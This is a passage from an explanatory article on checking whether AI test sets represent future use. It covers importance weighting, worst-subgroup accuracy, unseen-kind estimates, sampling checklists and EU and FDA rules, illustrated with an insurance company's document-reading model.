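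A kind of input that is present but very rare meets the condition but can still make the estimate unreliable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples. If the company's 1,000 labelled documents included only five handwritten pages, each would need a weight of 40, and misreading one more of them would lower the estimated accuracy by 4 percentage points. Capping the weights reduces this noise but brings back some of the bias.

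A small labelled sample of future data can reveal that either condition fails. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the weighted distribution of a model's errors on old data with the unweighted distribution of its errors on new data. A clear difference shows that the weights are wrong or that the answers have changed. Finding no difference does not prove that either condition holds, since the sample may be too small or two changes may cancel out.

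### Accuracy on the worst subgroup

An evaluator who can't even set ranges for the shares can measure how badly a model does on the worst part of the existing data. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) measure this as the highest average loss among all subgroups that make up at least a fraction α of the data. The evaluator chooses α and the attributes that can define a subgroup, such as age, race or prompt length, but doesn't have to list the subgroups.

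Once the expected loss for each combination of attributes is known, the evaluator sorts the data by expected loss and averages the loss over the worst fraction α. For model A, with the kind of document as the only attribute, the worst 5% of the archive is all handwriting, and accuracy there is 50%. The worst 20% is the handwriting plus some photos, with an accuracy of 72.5%. For the worst half, accuracy is 83%.

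The evaluator sees whether the model was right on each example, but not the expected loss for examples like it. Model A misreads 11% of the archive, so choosing the "worst 10%" by actual results would select only errors and give an accuracy of zero. To avoid this, Li, Namkoong and Xia fit a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes, average its highest predictions on another part, and correct for its errors.

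They suggest choosing α from the smallest group that matters. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, those aged 50 or over in the least common racial group made up 5% of patients, so α = 5% covers every group of that size. If the insurance company needs at least 75% accuracy, it can instead look for the smallest α at which the worst subgroup reaches that level. For model A this is 30%, so the model is at least 75% accurate on every subgroup that makes up at least 30% of the archive.

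The main objection is that the result can be too pessimistic, and Li, Namkoong and Xia themselves call the measure "conservative". For example, the largest weight in next year's forecast mix is 4, so the mix counts as a subgroup of 25% of the archive. Model A's accuracy on the worst subgroup of that size is 74%, but that subgroup is 20% handwriting and 80% photos, with no typed forms. The company knows that typed forms won't disappear, but the method doesn't use that knowledge. The bounds from the ranges do use it, and they give 80%.

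A low score may also be weak evidence about the model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient records, notes that the best achievable score differs between groups. If nobody could read a certain doctor's handwriting, that doctor's notes would be the worst subgroup for every model. The study's estimates for small groups were also imprecise.

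Worst-subgroup accuracy is most useful for comparing models. On the worst 25% of the archive, model B scores 80.2% against model A's 74%, which indicates that model A's lead on the whole archive depends on a large share of typed forms.

### How evenly a model performs

A wrong mix biases the score only to the extent that accuracy differs between kinds of input, so a model that performs evenly is less sensitive to the mix. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured evenness within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. They grouped questions to which a model gave similar distributions of answers and calculated its accuracy in each group. They combined these accuracies into a score called HARMONY, which is near 1 when groups of similar size have similar accuracy and near 0 when one group dominates.

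To test whether the score matters, they removed questions that were very similar to others and recalculated accuracy. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with a high score. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research and has a low score, it changed substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. The procedure may explain part of this difference, because it removed as few as 5% of the questions from the most even benchmarks and up to half from the least even. Still, the difference is consistent with the bias formula.

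Larger models performed more evenly than smaller ones in the Gemma and OLMo families, but less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families. Longer training eventually made two OLMo models perform more evenly, while their average accuracy changed only slightly.

HARMONY isn't a direct measure of sensitivity to the mix, because it also depends on the sizes of the groups and judges each gap against the model's typical spread:

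mₖ ∝ tₖ × exp( −((aₖ − ā)/b)² ), and HARMONY = −(1/log K) Σ mₖ log mₖ

Here tₖ is the share of group k, K the number of groups, ā the average accuracy and b a measure of how widely the group accuracies spread. The mₖ add up to 1. On the insurance company's archive, a model with the same accuracy on all three kinds would score only 0.68 because the archive is mostly typed forms, even though no change in the mix could affect its overall accuracy. Models A and B would both score 0.52, although accuracy differs by 45 points between kinds for model A and by 25 for model B. The accuracies on each kind are more informative than HARMONY for predicting the effect of a new mix, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as a complement to such figures.

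### Smoothing estimates for subgroups with few labels

Bounds, worst-subgroup accuracy and evenness all depend on accuracy estimates for each kind of input, which are noisy when labels are spread over many kinds. This noise makes a model's accuracy look less even than it is. If a model had exactly 80% accuracy on each of 34 kinds and the evaluator labelled 27 examples of each, the lowest of the 34 estimates would typically be about 63%.

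Kawano and colleagues reduce this noise by pulling each subgroup's estimate towards a prediction based on the other subgroups:

smoothed estimate = γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

In this formula, d is the sampling variance of the subgroup's own estimate, and σ² is the variance of the true accuracies around the predictions. Suppose model A reads 40% of one branch's pages correctly, the prediction for that branch is 50%, and true accuracies typically differ from predictions by 5 points. With 25 labelled pages, the branch's own estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so γ is 0.2 and the smoothed estimate is 48%. With 400 pages, γ is 0.8 and the smoothed estimate is 42%.

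Kawano and colleagues tested the method on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, for which they already had all of one language model's results. They drew 10% of the questions at random within each type, or about 27 per type. Accuracy estimates based only on a type's own labels had a typical error of 8.2 points. The best version of their method cut this to 5.9 points. Matching that with a type's own labels alone would take roughly 1.8 times as many labels. Across all the methods they compared, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time.

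Pooling alone helped little. Most of the improvement came from good predictions, in this case the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and from pooling more heavily across similar task types. When the predictions came from a single weaker model's answers, the error fell only to about 7 points.

Smoothing can hide an unusual subgroup. A branch where the scanner is broken will look more ordinary than it is, especially if it has few labels. Good average coverage of the intervals doesn't guarantee good coverage for that branch. Evaluators should therefore publish the unsmoothed estimate and the number of labels next to the smoothed estimate. Smoothing also doesn't remove the need for a probability sample.

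### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

None of these methods deals with a kind of input that nobody has seen. Repeated observations can give an idea of how common such inputs are. If a sample contains n examples and f₁ kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next example will be of a new kind is

unseen share ≈ f₁/n

The estimate comes from treating each example in turn as if it were the next to arrive. That example would be new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of f₁ of the n examples. If the company samples 1,000 documents and finds 12 form layouts that appear once each, about 1.2% of further documents should have a layout it hasn't seen. The model could get all or none of these right, so its overall accuracy could vary by up to about 1.2 percentage points.

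The estimate itself is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on its error that holds with 95% probability when examples are drawn independently. The bound works out to 16 percentage points either way for 1,000 examples and 1.6 points for 100,000. It covers every possible distribution, so the usual error is much smaller.

Good–Turing assumes that examples are independent draws from the population of interest. Chung and colleagues apply it to data gathered from several overlapping sources, where an item that many sources mention appears many times. The evaluator has to count these repeats before removing duplicates. The method fails if the sources all miss the same items. When Chung and colleagues paid people to list basketball players, for example, popular players came up most often. If everyone leaves out the same obscure players, the repeats make the list look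 more complete than it is. The company's archive has the same defect, because repeated layouts in it can't reveal the doctors' notes that go to the branches.

The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a population belongs to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. For recordings from wearable motion sensors, it defines kinds first by activity, then adds the sensor's tilt, then the intensity of movement. The number of kinds rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the estimated share of the population in kinds with too few examples rose too. With still finer definitions and a minimum of five examples, the estimated share was about 95%, and it was similar for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. Such a figure mostly reflects small samples and fine divisions. A model may still work well on a combination of tilt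 and walking speed that was missing from its data.

The recordings also show why the samples need to be independent. Pal and colleagues cut them into five-second windows that overlapped by half, so a movement that happened once could appear in two windows and no longer count as a kind seen once. This makes the unseen share look smaller than it is.

Teams testing language-model agents often want to know how likely a new kind of failure is. They tend to keep testing until the estimate looks low enough, which makes them likely to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often a team checks it. The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, session after session, that no new kind of failure will appear. The odds are fair if the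 chance of a new kind of failure is 10%. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the team can conclude that the chance has fallen below 10%. It can't rise again, because each new kind of failure the team sees leaves fewer to discover.

In a trial on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 identified kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. This is a weak assurance for so much testing, because the true chance started at around 15% and fell slowly, as there were so many rare kinds of failure.

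When the test sessions have a different mix of tasks from future use, Li, Hays and colleagues weight each new failure by its task's frequency in future use divided by that task's frequency in the test. They require this ratio to be known and to have an upper limit. An evaluator who knows only the limit can still get a rough bound. If no input will be more than four times as common next year as in the sample, an unseen share of 1.2% can grow to at most 4.8%. If some kinds of input have no chance of entering the sample, the ratio has no limit, so this method gives no bound.

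The bound also gives all failures equal weight, so misnaming a file and deleting a customer's database each count as one new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues note that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in testing could cause unlimited damage.

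## Checking whether a test set is representative

Someone deciding whether to accept a finished test set can check it in stages, starting with the checks that take the least effort. A set that fails a check may still be usable, because reweighting the examples or collecting a few more labels can fix some faults.

Suppose a contractor gives the insurance company 1,000 labelled documents, drawn at random from 10,000 in the archive, and reports that model A reads 89% of them correctly. Since then, the phone app has launched and the branches have begun scanning their post, so new documents now arrive in the forecast mix of 40% typed forms, 40% photos and 20% handwriting. A manager draws a random sample of 1,000 of these new documents, still unlabelled, across all channels.

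The manager shouldn't rely on the developer's assessment. Brown and colleagues point out that developers want a model that works in the field but also have a strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets.

### The record of how examples were chosen

A test set of 1,000 files could be a random sample or a collection of clean pages that staff picked out, and only a record of how the files were selected can show which. Puts and colleagues adapt a list of survey errors to machine learning, and it works well as a checklist for that record. They concede that the errors are hard to quantify, so a manager can use the list to find faults but not to measure them.

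| Source of error | What to look for in the record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | What counts as a correct answer | The test scores names, but the company needs amounts |
| Coverage | The list or stream that supplied the examples | No documents from the branches |
| Sampling | Each example's chance of selection | "Staff chose typical pages" |
| Non-response | Which chosen examples dropped out, and why | Annotators skipped illegible pages |
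| Measurement | Who supplied the correct answers | One clerk, with no second reader |
| Processing | What happened to the files before the test | Someone straightened the photos by hand |

Cleaning can improve training data but make test data less representative. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends processing test data only in ways that match real use. For example, if the finished product won't straighten photos, testers shouldn't straighten the test photos either.

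Adding up the design weights shows whether any sampled documents are missing. Each document in the contractor's sample represents 10 in the archive, so the weights should add up to 10,000. If they add up to 9,900, ten sampled documents are missing. Suppose annotators set aside ten illegible handwritten pages, all of which model A misread. Its accuracy on handwriting then appears to be 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, instead of 50%. If handwriting makes up 20% of future documents, omitting those pages raises the estimate of next year's accuracy by 2.5 points.

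If nobody recorded how the examples were chosen, the manager should not use the test set to estimate accuracy, because the later checks may reveal some selection bias but can't rule it out. The manager can still use the examples to look for failures.

### Comparing shares with a fresh sample

A clerk sorts the 1,000 new documents by kind and finds about 400 typed forms, 400 photos and 200 handwritten pages. The test set has 700, 250 and 50. (If the contractor had weighted the results, the manager would compare the weighted shares.)

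The manager should convert this difference into accuracy points rather than test it for statistical significance. In a large enough sample, even a one-point shift from typed forms to photos would be significant, but it would change model A's accuracy by only 0.15 points. Here, weighting the results by the new shares lowers the score from 89% to 80%, a drop far larger than any sensible tolerance. The manager should set that tolerance beforehand, for example at one point. The test set is still usable with the new weights. Estimating the shares from 1,000 documents adds a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is small compared with the 1.8 points from the labels.

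The manager can compare other features, such as page length, file size and region, in the same way. But if the manager tests twenty features at the usual 5% level, on average one will look different by chance even if the test set is representative. A single summary such as the Jensen–Shannon distance avoids that problem but doesn't measure the error in the accuracy estimate.

### Training a classifier to tell the two apart

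The kind of classifier that evaluators use to estimate importance weights can also compare many features at once, including combinations that nobody thought to count:

1. Put the 1,000 test documents and the 1,000 new ones together, without their correct answers, and mark which sample each came from.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict the sample. Keep each customer's documents in the same half, so that the classifier can't score well by recognizing customers.
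3. Measure how often the classifier is right on the other half.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can beat 50% only by luck, and with 1,000 held-out documents luck will rarely take it above 53%. To interpret a higher figure, let D be the share of the test set that would have to move to other kinds to match the new documents. With tₖ and pₖ as the shares of kind k in the two samples,

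D = ½ Σ |tₖ − pₖ|, and best possible accuracy = ½ + D/2

In the example, D is 0.30, so the best classifier based on kind is right 65% of the time. It guesses "test set" for every typed form and "new" for everything else. A real classifier may be less accurate, so its accuracy gives only a minimum for D, apart from luck.

A difference the classifier detects may not affect the model. For example, a new scanner that prints the date on every page could raise the classifier's accuracy to nearly 100% without affecting model A.

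To find out whether a difference matters, the manager can check the model's accuracy on the test documents that most resemble new ones. The classifier gives a typed form a 36% chance of being new, a photo 62% and a handwritten page 80%. Model A's accuracy is 95% on typed forms, 80% on photos and 50% on handwritten pages, so its reported accuracy is too high. If its accuracy were the same on all three, the difference would probably be harmless. This comparison fails when the classifier separates the samples almost perfectly, because then no test document resembles a new one. In that case, the manager should remove whatever reveals which sample a document came from, for example by cropping out the printed date, and retrain the classifier.

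A test set can be unrepresentative even if a classifier trained to tell its documents from new ones does no better than chance. Suppose 1% of new documents are of a kind that the test set lacks and the samples are otherwise alike. The best classifier would then be right 50.5% of the time, and it would take about 60,000 held-out documents to tell that reliably from guessing. If the model being tested misreads all the documents of the missing kind and 1% of the rest, its true error rate is about 2%, twice the rate measured on the test set. A classifier can also miss a common difference if it has the wrong features. For example, one that uses only page layout won't detect that the photos have become blurrier.

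Checking only the inputs cannot reveal that the correct answers have changed, as with the reversed dates described earlier. Suppose the company moves windscreen claims, which are 6% of its documents, from the motor department to a new one. If its routing model previously routed them all correctly, its error rate rises from 5.8% to 11.8%, although the documents look the same as before. The company can detect this only by determining the correct answers again.

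### Searching for missing kinds and near-duplicates

To look for kinds of documents missing from the test set, the manager can have a program find the most similar test document for each new one, then read the new documents with the poorest matches. The new sample should contain about 40 doctors' notes, which the test set lacks, and the company can label those to start filling the gap.

If someone reads all 1,000 new documents and finds that the test set includes every kind among them, then by the rule of three, kinds missing from the test set make up less than 0.3% of documents, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the channels that supplied the new sample. If the manager had drawn the new sample from the head-office mailroom, it and the test set would both lack the notes that doctors send to branches, and the gap would not show up in any of the checks so far.

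The manager should also search for near-duplicates. Near-duplicates within the test set can make its error bars too narrow, because of the design effect described earlier, and near-copies of training documents can make the score too high. Suppose 100 of the test documents have a near-copy in the training data, and model A reads 98% of those correctly and 88% of the rest. Its score on the whole test set is then the reported 89%.

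Customers will keep sending forms like those the model trained on, so deleting all 100 near-copies may be wrong. The manager should find out what share of new documents have a near-copy in the training data. If 10% do, the test set has the right proportion. If only 2% do, the near-copies should count for 2% of the score, which lowers it to 88.2%. The manager should remove any test file that is itself in the training data.

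### Labelling a small independent test set

The next check takes more work because it needs correct answers. The manager draws 200 of the new documents at random and has people label them without seeing model A's readings. For all but very simple tasks, Stollenwerk recommends some form of quality control, such as having two people label each document separately and then resolving the conflicts. If the two people disagree on 4% of documents, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2%.

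Model A should get about 80% of the 200 right, against the 89% that the contractor reported. The standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so this check would detect a nine-point bias about 85% of the time but a four-point bias only about a quarter of the time. Agreement between the two figures rules out only large errors.

If the figures disagree, the manager should compare model A's accuracy on old and new documents of each kind. If the model does equally well on both for every kind, the test set contains the kinds in the wrong proportions, and new weights will correct this. If it does worse on new photos, for example, the company needs more labelled examples of them. The new annotators may also be stricter than the old ones, so they should relabel about 100 of the contractor's documents to check.

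### Comparing the forecast with later outcomes

Even newly labelled documents come from the recent past, so the strongest check is to compare the forecast with later results. Only those results have inputs and correct answers from the forecast period. The company would write down its forecast before using the model, then label a random sample of documents every month. OpenAI checked its forecasts of misbehaviour after release in a similar way. Customer complaints can't replace the random sample, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. The company should compare accuracy on each kind of document as well as overall, because a forecast that is too high for one kind and too low for another can still match the total.

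These results arrive too late for today's decision, but the manager can ask how the contractor's earlier forecasts turned out.

Follow-up of this sort seems to be rare in medicine. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. These figures don't show how often anyone compares a device's expected accuracy with its later accuracy, because it is harder to determine whether a device helps patients than whether it is accurate, and manufacturers may hold unpublished data.

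### What regulators require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems. As currently worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it requires test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the system is meant for, and must reflect the setting where people will use the system. Providers must also address their assumptions about what the data represent and identify any gaps that prevent compliance.

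These rules don't apply yet. The whole Act was due to apply by 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product law. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards, and it leaves the wording on representativeness unchanged. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

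Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently" or specify a measure, threshold or test. It also ties representativeness to the intended purpose, which the provider specifies, so the provider largely chooses the target population. If the Act covered the insurance company's model, a provider could describe the product as one for head-office post and argue that the archive sample was representative.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance dates from January 2025 and is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal requirements. The draft asks manufacturers to:

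- explain how the data represent the intended patients, including their diseases, demographics, and the equipment and sites involved
- report the collection dates, the criteria for including patients and the results for subgroups
- keep test data away from developers and, in general, take them from sites that supplied no development data
- explain how any foreign data compare with US patients and medical practice.

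The draft gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what "may be appropriate", not as a minimum. Three sites can leave a lot of uncertainty. If a device's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over three randomly chosen hospitals has a standard error of about 2.9 points, however many patients each has. The draft's discussion of representativeness sets no limit on how far the test patients may differ from the intended ones and doesn't explain how to weight the results.

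The FDA's approach to generative AI is less settled. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### What a report should state

Brown and colleagues want evaluators to tell a model's users what they assumed, so that the users know the conditions under which the model should perform as tested. For model A, a report should state:

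- **Target population:** every document that customers, brokers, repair shops and doctors will send in the coming year.
- **Frame:** the archive, which lacks doctors' notes and most handwritten claim forms.
- **Dates:** when the documents arrived, when annotators labelled them and which period the accuracy figure covers.
- **Exclusions:** blank pages, which software removes before the model runs, and any sampled documents that dropped out, with reasons.
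- **Inclusion probabilities:** 1 in 10 for every archived document and zero for anything outside the archive.
- **Weights:** 0.57 for typed forms, 1.6 for photos and 4 for handwritten pages.
- **Subgroup results:** 95% of 700 typed forms, 80% of 250 photos and 50% of 50 handwritten pages, each with its margin of error.
- **Mixes for which the figure holds:** 80% at the 40/40/20 mix, with a standard error of 1.8 points, if the model reads doctors' notes as well as other handwriting. If the shares fall anywhere between the archive's and the forecast's, accuracy is between 80% and 89%, before sampling error.
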